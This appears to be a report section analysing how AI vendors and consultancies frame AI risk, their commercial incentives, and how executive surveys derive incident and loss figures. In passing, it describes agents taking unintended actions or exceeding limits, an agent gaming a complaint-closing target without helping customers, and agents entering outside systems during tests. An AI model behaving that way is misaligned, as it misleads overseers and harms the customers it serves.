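# How enterprise vendors and consultancies frame AI risk for the organisations deploying it

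## Who advises organisations on AI risk, and what they sell

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it. A hospital or bank usually pays for access to a model instead of training its own, and pays other firms to connect the model to its records and staff. The product comes with advice, including on what might go wrong, such as false answers, leaked data, breaches of the law or software taking actions nobody wanted. Much of that advice comes from firms that sell the technology, its installation or the means of controlling it.

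Organisations that buy AI systems get advice on AI risk from reports, surveys, product documentation and sales meetings. This advice matters because the buyers make most of the decisions that follow, such as how hard to test a system, how closely to watch it in use, and whom to tell when it fails. Researchers have rarely measured whether the advice changes those decisions, so this section starts with who gives it and what they earn.

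### One purchase and its parties

The consultancy Slalom built United Airlines a tool that customises passengers' flight updates, according to Horses for Sources' *How Anthropic is devouring IT services*. The tool runs on Anthropic's model Claude, which Slalom accessed through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Four companies were involved, including United, and a large buyer will often hire a fifth to advise on strategy or on the rules such a tool should follow.

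The model developer trains the model and sells access to it through subscriptions or metered charges. Much of that income comes from businesses. TechInformed reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, drew roughly 40% of its revenue from enterprises in January 2026, and that its finance chief expected the share to be close to 50% by the end of the year. Developers publish model documentation, product announcements and customer success stories for buyers.

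The cloud vendor rents out computing power and often resells access to other companies' models. Its characteristic publication, besides technical manuals, is the shared responsibility model, a table or diagram showing which tasks the vendor performs and which fall to the customer. ("Vendor" here covers developers and cloud companies alike, and anyone else selling software with AI in it.)

A systems integrator is a consultancy that builds a vendor's products into a client's existing systems. Accenture, the largest discussed here, had about 9,000 clients and $69.7 billion of revenue in the year to August 2025, according to its *2025 Irish Statutory Accounts* (2025). It charges for projects and for running clients' operations afterwards. In some of its contracts, according to the same accounts, part of the fee depends on results such as cost savings, extra revenue, meeting business goals or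 keeping to schedule. Integrators publish case studies, research reports and surveys of executives.

Other consultancies mainly sell advice. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) help boards decide where to use AI. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) also advise on strategy, as well as on controls, compliance and audit. *Analyzing the themes of Artificial Intelligence as framed by the Big Four* (Bruno and Skoglund, 2024), a master's thesis from Gothenburg, puts consultancy at about 71% of those firms' 2023 revenue. That share is so large that it probably includes tax advice. Consultancies produce frameworks, surveys and maturity scores. The scores rate how developed a client's AI controls are, usually based on the client's own answers.

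The airline pays all of them. It is the deployer here, a term for any organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers or staff.

### Framing, evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting

Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, so that a certain problem and remedy seem natural. Two brochures about an AI tool that sends flight updates could both be entirely true and still suggest different remedies. One that treats the tool mainly as a possible leak of passenger data makes security software look like the obvious purchase, while one that emphasises wrong gate numbers suggests more checking of messages before they go out.

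Evaluation means testing a system's behaviour against stated criteria, before deployment or after a change. An airline might run a thousand past delays through the tool and count the messages that give the wrong departure time. Monitoring means continuing to observe the system in use. If complaints about wrong messages double in a week, someone should notice and find out why.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, though the exact definition varies across surveys and laws. Incident reporting means telling someone outside the team concerned, such as the vendor, a regulator or the public. If the airline's tool sends passengers to the wrong terminal and the project team fixes it without telling anyone else, the incident has not been reported. Telling the model's developer about the fault would count as a report.

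### Alliances between advisers and developers

Since late 2025 the largest consultancies have formed partnerships with the companies whose models they might advise clients to buy or avoid. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which committed to training about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. PwC followed in February 2026 with a collaboration that covers finance and healthcare. According to Horses for Sources, PwC is developing risk frameworks around Claude as well as plugins and new workflows, so it is helping both to install the model and to write the controls for it.

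OpenAI made its main move the same month, when *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) set out multi-year partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini to deploy agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools instead of only producing text. According to Fortune (2026), McKinsey and BCG work on strategy and operating models, while Accenture and Capgemini do the integration. KPMG announced its own alliance with OpenAI in July (Gaetano, 2026, *KPMG working with OpenAI on new enterprise tech model*), and IBM did so in August (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

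None of this binds a consultancy to a single supplier. Quinn points out in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four of OpenAI's February partners already had deals with its rivals. A client may therefore get a fair comparison between Claude and ChatGPT, but whether to deploy anything at all is a harder question to put to such an adviser.

The developers' partner programmes reward consultancies for bringing in business as well as for technical skill. Anthropic ranks consultancies in tiers, which customers can see in a public directory. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) sets the minimum for the top tier at 1,000 certified staff, 100 joint customers running Claude in production and 15 published customer stories. Firms that send Anthropic new business earn separate referral credit. In June OpenAI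 (2026) launched a $150 million programme that aims to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. Its tiers depend on sales performance, joint selling, technical skill and deployment experience.

A consultancy that talks a client out of a bad deployment gains nothing on Anthropic's count of live customers. The announcement does not list testing after launch or incident handling among its measures. In CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*, however, Karl Kadon, Anthropic's head of partner experience, says the programme is about measurable outcomes and a record of responsible deployment. The company was planning a further incentive for deployments that advance customers' results. How much this incentive would change depends on whether Anthropic counts an avoided failure as a result.

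Some advisers have invested in a company that deploys AI. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places engineers inside client organisations to build AI systems. OpenAI owns the majority, and the initial investment of more than $4 billion includes money from McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. Bain's private equity clients get priority access to the joint work, according to TechInformed. The three firms therefore advise companies on AI while owning shares in a business that profits when those companies adopt it. They have also helped to fund a possible competitor. Anthropic announced its own services company at about the same time, according to CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own*, so AI developers are moving into consultancy work while consultancies invest in AI deployment.

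### Reassurance and alarm

A firm paid to install AI benefits when clients feel safe going ahead. The Accenture and Anthropic announcement promised clients "faster deployment with less risk". It said clients could call on Accenture's Claude experts instead of building AI capabilities from scratch, but it gave no measurement of the risk before or after.

Firms that sell governance, security or assurance (independent checking of a client's systems or controls) do better when clients are worried. Risk consultancies have an extra reason to look for clients who are worried about AI. Forrester's *Announcing The Inaugural Risk Consulting Services Landscape, Q3 2026* (2026) reports that much of their revenue once came from internal audit support and controls testing, and that this business has "evaporated" in two years. The firms have moved their consultants to AI risk, where demand "scarcely existed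 three years ago".

Many companies sit on both sides, and Accenture's accounts to its investors give the best view of the proportions.

| Accenture, year to August 2025 | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All work | $69.7 billion | 100% |
| Cybersecurity services | $10 billion | about 14% |
| Generative AI | $2.7 billion | about 4% |

Accenture then earned far more from protecting systems than from the work it labelled generative AI, though the two categories may overlap and much of the security work has nothing to do with AI. The generative AI figure, which had tripled in a year, comes from Constellation Research's *Accenture*, and the security figure comes from Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026).

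According to Constellation Research's *Accenture says advanced AI is so pervasive it won't break it out*, Accenture signed $2.2 billion of contracts for what it calls advanced AI in the quarter to November 2025, twice the figure of a year earlier. It then stopped publishing the number, saying AI had spread through all its work. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* that the firm's total revenue reached $74.2 billion in the year to August 2026, and that more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with it that year.

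Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, gave both messages in the June 2026 investor call. Sweet called AI a "tailwind" for the firm. She also announced the purchase of a controlling stake in Dragos, which protects the control systems of power grids and factories, and said "the urgency is real" because AI and geopolitical risk were increasing the need for such protection. When an analyst asked why the firm was putting security ahead of other ways to win in AI, Sweet answered that a company cannot succeed in AI without security. Because she was speaking to investors, her remarks are evidence of Accenture's commercial strategy and only indirect evidence of what clients hear.

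IBM's *OpenAI consulting services* (2026) offers both to speed up AI deployment and to help clients "manage AI risk with confidence". Near the top, the page links to IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches, one of the surveys from which the field gets its loss figures.

The two interests conflict in principle, but a firm that sells both services can combine them in one pitch by telling clients that the danger is serious and that the firm can deal with it. If commercial interest shapes the advice, it should focus on dangers that products are sold to address, and give less room to other dangers and to the option of waiting or buying less. So far, this is only a prediction based on incentives.

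Advisers may also depend on the vendors whose products they assess. Accenture reports in its accounts that "a very significant portion" of its revenue depends on technology from its partners, some of which are also large clients. VectorShift, summarising the September 2025 earnings call, puts the share of revenue from work with the ten biggest partners at 60%, across all kinds of technology, including AI. An adviser in that position has an obvious reason to be tactful about its partners' products, although the figure does not show that it has ever held back a warning.

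### What the sellers know

The sellers also have a good claim to be heard. They see far more systems in use than any one buyer does. Accenture had delivered 11,000 advanced AI projects by December 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. OpenAI counts more than a million businesses among its users, and argues that its Deployment Company's partners, who work with many thousands of organisations, can see which ways of deploying AI carry over from one company to the next. A firm that has watched the same mistake in forty projects can warn the forty-first client. (OpenAI's own description of this knowledge is about where AI creates value. It does not mention a record of failures.)

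Many buyers could not easily replace the advice. Forrester finds that demand for AI inside companies "vastly outstrips" the ability of their risk staff to understand and manage it, and that the business goes ahead regardless. Having more risk staff does not close the gap by itself. Forrester's *Risk Consulting Firms Are Getting Shaken, Not Stirred, By AI* mentions a global bank where more than 2,500 people carry out risk and control assessments by hand. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since it sells guidance on choosing a risk consultancy, but its account is consistent with how quickly companies have been buying AI.

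Reputation gives the sellers some reason to be accurate. Accenture has worked with 195 of its 200 largest clients for ten years or more, and its accounts list failed projects and security incidents as risks to its reputation. I expect this incentive to work best against failures that the client can see and trace to the adviser, such as a system that never runs, and less well against wrong answers that build up slowly without anyone counting them.

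A claim about AI risk can be true even if the seller profits from it. Sweet told investors that at least one in two of Accenture's advanced AI projects leads to a data project, which is more work for Accenture, but the clients' data may well have been in poor order. Judging whether a warning or an assurance is sound requires looking beyond the seller's motive to how a survey chose its respondents, what the seller will promise in a contract, and what deployers did after taking the advice.

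## Which risks the material stresses and which it leaves out

To test whether vendors and consultancies stress the risks they can sell remedies for, a researcher needs a record of what they have published and an independent list of AI risks to compare it with. The record is thin, consisting of two master's theses on the Big Four accounting firms and whatever a reader can gather from individual documents. The list is much better, because researchers at MIT have sorted published AI risks into 24 kinds, and in late 2025 a team asked 272 experts how serious each kind is and who should deal with it.

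### Two student theses on the Big Four

Bruno and Skoglund, two students, collected 66 documents about AI from the four firms' global websites, published between 2021 and April 2024. They drew up word lists for five topics (benefits, risks, employees, ethics and regulation) and used a program to count the matching words in each document. For each topic they kept the five documents with the highest share of matching words, which left 25. They then read these, labelled passages by subject and grouped the labels into twelve themes.

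Six of the twelve themes are about AI's growth and benefits: adoption and investment, competitive advantage, AI's transformative role, innovation, productivity, and AI as an aid to risk management. The other six are ethics, cybersecurity and data privacy, data quality, governance and compliance, employees' dealings with AI, and regulation. Bruno and Skoglund find that, among the dangers, the firms treat cybersecurity and privacy as "paramount". The firms write mostly about transparency, accountability and trust when they discuss ethics.

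The method made some of this likely, because a sample chosen for its density of words about ethics or regulation will contain a lot about both. At least two of the 25 documents are about security, judging by their titles (KPMG's *Cybersecurity considerations 2024* and PwC's *For GenAI-enabled threats, fight fire with fire*). The thesis does not report how much space each theme takes up. Bruno and Skoglund began with a theme called "Other Risks" and dropped it as too general, so they could have lost a danger that the firms raised only now and then. Their collection also ends before companies used agents widely.

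Hadaoui's (2026) Kaunas thesis, *Auditing Financial Statements of Clients Using High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, covers later publications by the same firms. Hadaoui coded passages in three documents per firm from 2023 to 2025, totalling 699 pages, under five preset headings. Governance and assurance came up most at all four firms, while audit risk got comparatively little attention. Professional scepticism, the auditor's duty to question what a client presents, got the least.

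Nine of Hadaoui's twelve documents are audit quality or transparency reports, in which a firm accounts for its own audits rather than advising clients. Deloitte supplied more than half of the pages but none of the three publications about AI itself. The fixed headings also limit what the thesis could find, since none of them covered job losses, even if a firm had written about them.

In the two student theses, Bruno and Skoglund excluded documents they judged superficial or promotional, and Hadaoui excluded those that mainly advertise services. This was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the documents in which a commercial slant should be strongest and left the firms' more careful output.

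The firms write a great deal about governance, which they also sell. In a 2023 survey report quoted by Bruno and Skoglund, KPMG found that three in four people would trust an AI system more if it came with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, independent ethics reviews and certification. Those safeguards may well deserve the trust, but they are also close to the work accounting firms like KPMG do.

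### Seven documents beside the MIT list

Peter Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository by collecting 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They sorted most of them into 24 kinds under seven domains:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- people's interaction with AI
- social, economic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of AI systems themselves

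The list's 24 items range from fraud to the welfare of AI systems. It was not designed as a checklist for buyers, so leaving some items out of a brochure is not necessarily a flaw.

The table below sets seven documents beside the list. The strategy consultancy is represented by McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) and the systems integrator by Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025). The other five come from Bruno and Skoglund's collection and are older:

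- Deloitte's *AI for work relationships may be a great untapped opportunity* (2022)
- PwC's *Managing the risks of generative AI* (2023)
- PwC's *What is responsible AI and how can it help harness trusted generative AI?* (2023)
- KPMG's *Cybersecurity considerations 2024*
- EY's *How to confidently use AI to create value* (2024)

This is an illustrative reading, not a representative sample. It includes no cloud vendor, so it doesn't show what Amazon, Microsoft or Google tell their customers. The Big Four entries are based on passages that Bruno and Skoglund quote or summarise, and the Infosys entry is based on an account of the company's report on Springer Professional, a German trade site. A risk missing from a row may still appear elsewhere in the original document.

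| Document | Dangers it raises | Nearest kinds in the MIT list |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2022 | Unexplained decisions, privacy, unsafe systems, manipulation, bias or poor results, job losses, surveillance | Transparency; privacy; robustness; disinformation and influence; discrimination; inequality and unemployment |
| PwC, *Managing the risks*, 2023 | Legal trouble from poor supervision | None |
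| PwC, *What is responsible AI*, 2023 | Confident false answers, use of copyrighted material | False information; none for copyright |
| KPMG, 2024 | Cyber threats, privacy, loss of customers' trust | Security vulnerabilities; cyberattacks; privacy |
| EY, 2024 | Overreliance, with narrower and worse output | Overreliance |
| Infosys, 2025 | Data breaches, wrong predictions, bias, breaches of the law | Privacy; robustness; discrimination; none for breaches of the law |
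| McKinsey, 2026 | Inaccuracy, cybersecurity, privacy, infringement of intellectual property, agents taking unintended actions | False information; security vulnerabilities; privacy; misalignment |

Inaccuracy, security, privacy and compliance dominate. Every row contains at least one of the four, and poor or false output appears in five of the seven rows. Part of this emphasis may come from buyers' own concerns. McKinsey's article reports that its survey respondents put inaccuracy and cybersecurity at the top of the risks they consider relevant.

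The MIT list does not include compliance. The category with the most similar name, "governance failure", means that laws and oversight have failed to keep up with AI, whereas PwC is worried about companies breaking existing laws. The MIT list is meant to describe harms and their causes, but an adviser to a company also describes what those harms will cost the company, including fines.

### Whose harm the advice is about

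If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group, the bank may face a lawsuit and bad press, while the applicants go without their loans. One expert in the Delphi study used nearly the same example to complain that the survey's categories had no proper place for people affected by a system's decisions who don't use the system and may never see it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to each of 24 risks. They rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of them. They typically rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most of the risks.

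Commercial advice tends to describe losses to the deployer. Infosys reports that damage from AI incidents is mostly direct financial loss to the business, but that executives fear reputational damage more. PwC, in *Managing the risks of generative AI*, tells companies that balancing risk against reward will help them win trust and get ahead of competitors. McKinsey ends its article by saying that poor governance leads to slower adoption, costlier incidents and less trust.

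McKinsey lists slower adoption as a harm in itself. An adviser who accepts this will find it hard to recommend slowing down, even where that would be the best protection. Infosys goes further in its *Responsible AI Radar infographic* (2025), which includes the line "More responsible AI means more AI". This fits the prediction that sellers' advice would leave little room for waiting or buying less.

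There is a good practical case for writing about risk in this way. A manager who would ignore an appeal to fairness may still pay for a bias test to avoid a lawsuit, and loan applicants benefit whatever the motive. This works when the people harmed can notice, complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. But an adviser who counts only the client's losses will leave out harms that never come back to the company, as when a customer does not find out that a model misjudged her, or when a job cut saves the employer money and the employee loses her income.

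Some of the documents cover more than the client's own losses. Deloitte's 2022 list of ethical risks includes manipulation of people's thinking, surveillance and the elimination of jobs. The Infosys infographic reports how many companies monitor the environmental impact of their AI projects, a harm that falls mostly on others.

### Overreliance and job loss

The MIT list defines overreliance broadly, to include emotional dependence on a chatbot, misplaced trust in a medical emergency and the gradual weakening of people's autonomy. EY's version is narrower and warns that workers who lean too heavily on generative tools may produce work that is less varied and worse on average. EY recommends review by human experts, and PwC similarly advises treating AI output as a first draft that somebody must verify.

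This advice is useful, and it requires staff time instead of another product. But it works only if the reviewers do not trust the tool too much themselves. A lawyer who has found no mistakes in the last two hundred summaries may only skim the next one. To know whether review works, a deployer would have to plant some errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Human oversight comes up throughout Bruno and Skoglund's account of the Big Four, but the passages they quote do not mention such a check.

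The experts were divided on how much overreliance matters. It ranked 20th for severity, which each expert judged only for risks in their own field. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that worried them most, it ranked eighth. A risk report that covers overreliance only briefly is therefore easier to defend by the severity ranking than by the ranking of the panel's top worries.

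The firms' treatment of job loss has varied. Deloitte counted it as an ethical risk in 2022, but a year later wrote in *Ensuring a human-centered approach to AI* that generative AI at its best "is not about replacement or substitution; it is about augmentation". Bruno and Skoglund find this view across the four firms, along with calls for more training. Their collection includes a PwC title, *Who's afraid of AI? Most employees aren't*.

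The text of McKinsey's article on AI trust does not mention job loss, although its charts cover more risks than the text discusses. McKinsey covers staffing in a separate survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), which found that the share of respondents who had expected their workforce to shrink was about double the share who reported a year later that it had. That is a reason to be cautious about the more alarming forecasts, though one year is a short test and jobs can get worse even if headcount is stable.

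Training helps employees whose jobs disappear less than it helps those whose jobs change, and a deployer who reads only about augmentation will not learn to plan for job losses. Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment by 2030 at 11%, even if governments and companies take reasonable, affordable precautions.

### Dependence on one vendor

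A company that builds its customer service around one model has a problem if the supplier raises the price, withdraws the model or suffers a long outage. McKinsey's text on AI trust does not discuss this risk, and it is not in Bruno and Skoglund's twelve themes or the MIT list. The nearest category in the MIT list, power centralisation, covers the concentration of wealth and control among those who own advanced AI, which is a much larger problem than one company's dependence on a single supplier.

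Because of that gap in the standard used for comparison, the comparison cannot show whether sellers are avoiding the subject. Their incentives do not show this either. A consultancy with a large practice built on one developer's model has a reason to keep quiet about being tied to it, but one allied with many developers could profit by warning clients about dependence and then connecting them to a second supplier. Consultancies may also treat the subject as a purchasing matter and write about it outside their risk reports.

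### Agents that do the wrong thing

McKinsey's article marks a clear change from the older Big Four material. McKinsey writes that companies used to worry about AI systems saying the wrong thing and must now also deal with systems "doing the wrong thing", such as agents that take unintended actions, misuse tools or go beyond their limits. It has added a fifth dimension, the governance and control of agents, to the model it uses to score companies' responsible AI. None of the twelve themes that Bruno and Skoglund found is close to this concern with what agents do.

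The MIT list separates several dangers that McKinsey groups together. One is misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users, for example because its training rewarded a shortcut. Another is harm from interactions between AI systems, such as when one agent's error leads to a series of others. McKinsey mentions that AI systems now interact with other systems but does not explain why an agent might depart from its instructions. It recommends clear accountability, strong controls and effective monitoring, but does not describe how to test an agent before deploying it.

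The right remedy depends on the cause of the problem. If an agent deletes files because it has access to folders it never needed, removing that access solves the problem. But an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them without helping anybody. Access controls will not prevent this, because the agent needs permission to close complaints. Somebody has to check whether customers got an answer, ideally in tests before the agent deals with real customers.

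Some recent advice about agents encourages wider use rather than restraint. Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026), in *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a report by the analyst firm HFS Research in partnership with Infosys, identify the way companies are organised as the obstacle to wider use. They warn that autonomy breaks down where nobody clearly owns the work, and that most companies' foundations are too fragile for it. In the subtitle they promise to show how to join the 6% of companies that are scaling agents across the whole enterprise, though a deployer could take their warnings as a reason to wait.

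Later in 2026, AI agents entered real outside systems during tests. Comparing what a firm told clients about agents before and after those incidents could show whether its guidance responds to events. The sources here with known dates are too early for that comparison. McKinsey ran its survey in December 2025 and January 2026, Infosys published its report in 2025, and both theses stop at or before the end of 2025. These sources do show that at least one large consultancy had named the general danger beforehand, so a real change in guidance would be more specific, such as instructions for confining an agent during a test and checking that the confinement works.

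### How serious the experts think the risks are

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Participants give ratings and reasons, see the others' anonymous answers, and may then change their minds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. The third level, "substantial", means up to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies add no new precautions, and another assuming they add practical, cost-effective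 ones.

The table lists the five risks with the highest severity when nobody adds precautions. The last column comes from a companion paper, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports how responsible the same experts hold deployers for each risk. On that scale, 4 means "highly" and 5 "primarily" responsible.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Deployers' responsibility (1–5) |
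|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 4.1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.8 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 4.1 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.7 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 4.0 |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could let an AI system cause mass harm through misuse, accident or its own misbehaviour. Competitive dynamics are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

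Commercial advice covers some of what the experts fear most, including false information and, in part, cyberattacks. But consultancies write about a client whose chatbot gives wrong answers or whose network is attacked. The experts were also thinking of whole populations acting on false beliefs, and of people using AI to build biological weapons.

The other three risks in the table do not appear in McKinsey's text or among the twelve Big Four themes. The MIT list treats competition as a risk, whereas the Big Four present a competitive edge as a reason to adopt AI. The race in the MIT list is between developers or states rather than between retailers, but retailers in a hurry to adopt AI are good customers for the developers in that race.

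The top five severity figures lie within 0.05 of a point of each other, so their order means little. The experts rated only risks they knew well, with between 34 and 163 calling themselves knowledgeable about each. People who specialise in a danger may overrate it, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on the analysis. The study is good evidence that specialists worry about a wider range of harms than consultancies write about, but much weaker evidence for any single percentage.

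### What a client can act on

An adviser could answer that none of this is a fault. A hospital cannot stop a race between AI developers, and a risk report that covered all 24 kinds would bury the ones the hospital's managers can act on. Which risks matter also depends on the use. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues give the example of one vision model with two buyers. A hospital using it to diagnose skin cancer should worry that it works less well on darker skin, while a retailer using it to inspect returned goods should worry about fraudsters fooling it. Good advice to either buyer would leave out a great deal.

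The Delphi study gives this answer some support. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by deployers or users would come too late or be too small to prevent the most severe harms. They want governments and the developers of general-purpose AI to keep the main responsibility, while others add further layers of protection.

The experts nevertheless expected a lot from deployers, giving them an average responsibility score of at least 3.7 for every risk in the comparison. The highest score was 4.7, for harm from interacting AI systems. Environmental harm scored 4.6, several risks, including security and privacy, scored 4.3, overreliance scored 4.1, and inequality and unemployment scored 3.9. The experts seem to have been selective in giving high scores, since those for companies that supply computing power and data ranged from 4.8 down to about 2.4.

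Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and the experts gave a single score for all three. A score of 3.7 for power centralisation could therefore mean that deployers can do something about it or only that they ought to try. The study also did not ask which precautions work.

The adviser's answer therefore has to be judged separately for each risk. It is convincing for the race between developers, where one buyer's decision changes almost nothing. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a deployer chooses which model to use and what it can access. It fails for overreliance, job loss and dependence on one vendor, because the deployer decides how much time reviewers get, whether to cut jobs and whether to keep a second supplier ready. The deployer can also decide not to deploy.

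A deployer's power to act also depends on what it has bought. One Delphi expert argued that when developers switch on the bias detection in Microsoft's Azure cloud and trust it to work as advertised, the cloud provider becomes highly responsible for the result. Another argued that users should bear more of the responsibility, comparing AI to a knife whose maker could prevent stabbings only by selling it blunt.

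## How survey reports produce figures about AI losses and incidents

Vendors and consultancies base much of their advice on AI risk on surveys of executives, but their headline figures differ widely. McKinsey reports that about 8% of organisations have had an AI incident. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), which covers McKinsey's broader annual survey, reports that 51% have suffered at least one negative consequence of using AI. Infosys reports that 95% have had an incident, and EY (2025) finds that 99% of large companies have lost money through AI-related risks. The firms carried out all four surveys between March 2025 and January 2026.

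A bank that believed the 99% figure would probably spend more on testing than one that believed the 8% figure, so it matters what each firm counted.

### What each firm counted

| Survey | Who answered | Period covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, AI trust, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 people with responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment | One year (as in the previous edition) | An event causing one of four broad kinds of harm | 8% |
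| McKinsey, State of AI, June to July 2025 | 1,753 people at all levels, in organisations that regularly use AI | One year | A negative consequence from any of 14 risks | 51% |
| Infosys, March to April 2025 | 1,502 directors and top executives, in companies with revenue above $1 billion | Two years | Any of eight kinds of incident | 95% |
| EY, July to August 2025 | 975 top executives, in companies with revenue above $1 billion | Not given in the press release | A financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |

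The 8% figure uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, runs the survey with McKinsey. An event counts as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or certain legal rights, or harms property, communities or the environment.

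The same mistake could count in some surveys and not in others, because their definitions differ. Suppose a retailer's chatbot quotes last month's prices for a weekend, and the retailer honours them at a cost of $20,000. The survey that uses the OECD definition of an incident would probably not count this, unless the lost money qualifies as harm to property. Singla and colleagues would count it as a consequence of inaccuracy, Infosys as an inaccurate prediction and EY as a financial loss.

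Infosys also counts "lack of explainability" as a kind of incident, and 30% of its respondents reported it. Many AI models are hard to explain, so a company could report this even if nothing had gone wrong.

The definition probably explains most of the difference between 8% and the other figures. The period covered explains some of the rest. If 51% of organisations have trouble in any given year, and trouble in one year doesn't affect the chance of trouble in the next, then 76% will have trouble at least once in two years. The real figure would be lower, because the same organisations probably have trouble repeatedly. A second year therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between 51% and 95%.

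Company size should matter too, since large companies run more AI systems. Infosys and EY surveyed only companies with revenue above $1 billion, whereas 38% of the participants in McKinsey's annual survey worked for organisations that large. The respondents' jobs are a less likely explanation. People who work on AI governance ought to hear about more incidents than other employees do, yet they gave the lowest figure of the four. (They might also be more reluctant to admit to one.)

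Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) also includes two surveys with very different results. In the first edition of the McKinsey trust survey, with 759 respondents, 8% of organisations reported an incident. Stanford researchers and Accenture surveyed 1,500 organisations with revenue of at least $500 million, asking about particular kinds of incident over two years. Of these, 56% reported adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), 55% privacy violations and 46% performance failures. Listing kinds of incident may help respondents remember them, but it may also encourage respondents to select at least one.

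In their notes on method, McKinsey, Infosys and EY give neither response rates nor the full wording of the question about incidents or losses. Executives who have had trouble with AI may be more or less willing than others to answer a survey on responsible AI. Without a response rate, outsiders can't judge how much this could bias the results.

### EY's average loss of $4.4 million

EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* gives an average loss of $4.4 million for companies that had experienced AI risks, and a total of $4.3 billion for all 975 respondents. The total is roughly the average multiplied by the number of respondents, so with 2,000 respondents and the same average it would have been $8.8 billion. It adds no information about how dangerous AI is beyond the average. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY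 survey shows* (2025) gives the total as $4.4 billion.

It is unclear what EY counts as a loss. EY attributes the losses to "AI-related incidents" near the top of its article, to "AI-related risks" further down, and to "unmanaged AI risks" in its British press release (EY, 2025). The last phrase suggests that the companies lacked controls, but respondents had on average adopted seven of the ten responsible AI measures EY asked about.

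The most common problems were breaches of AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes the sustainability problem among the 100 British companies in the sample as high energy use. If a company misses its emissions target because its AI systems use a lot of electricity, an executive could count the electricity bill as a loss, or the cost of carbon credits, or nothing. Infosecurity Magazine says the British losses occurred over the past year.

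EY calls its estimate conservative, but its press release does not explain the calculation. The release also describes the sample inconsistently. The main text mentions 11 roles and fieldwork in August and September, while the note on method gives 10 roles and fieldwork in July and August. EY groups companies by losses, using thresholds of $1 million and $10 million, which suggests that executives chose from ranges rather than entering exact sums. If so, EY had to choose a figure to represent each range.

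The value a report assigns to each range of losses can matter more than the companies' answers. If 35 of 100 companies lost up to $1 million, 50 lost between $1 million and $10 million, and 15 lost more, counting every company at the bottom of its range gives an average of $2 million. Using the middle of the two lower ranges and guessing $15 million for the top one gives about $5.2 million.

Infosys asked respondents for loss ranges and published the results, so readers can check its arithmetic. It reports an average loss of about $800,000 over two years and a total of between $750 million and $1.5 billion for its sample. Using the bottom of every range gives almost exactly the $750 million figure.

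Infosys and EY surveyed senior people in companies of similar size, a few months apart, but reported very different losses from AI. In EY's survey, 64% of companies had lost more than $1 million, compared with 26% in Infosys's, even though Infosys asked about losses over two years. Part of the difference arises because Infosys left out some losses, including fines, damage to reputation and the cost of data breaches linked to data management. Few executives in either survey could look up their company's losses, because the cost of a faulty AI system is usually spread over refunds, staff time and legal fees.

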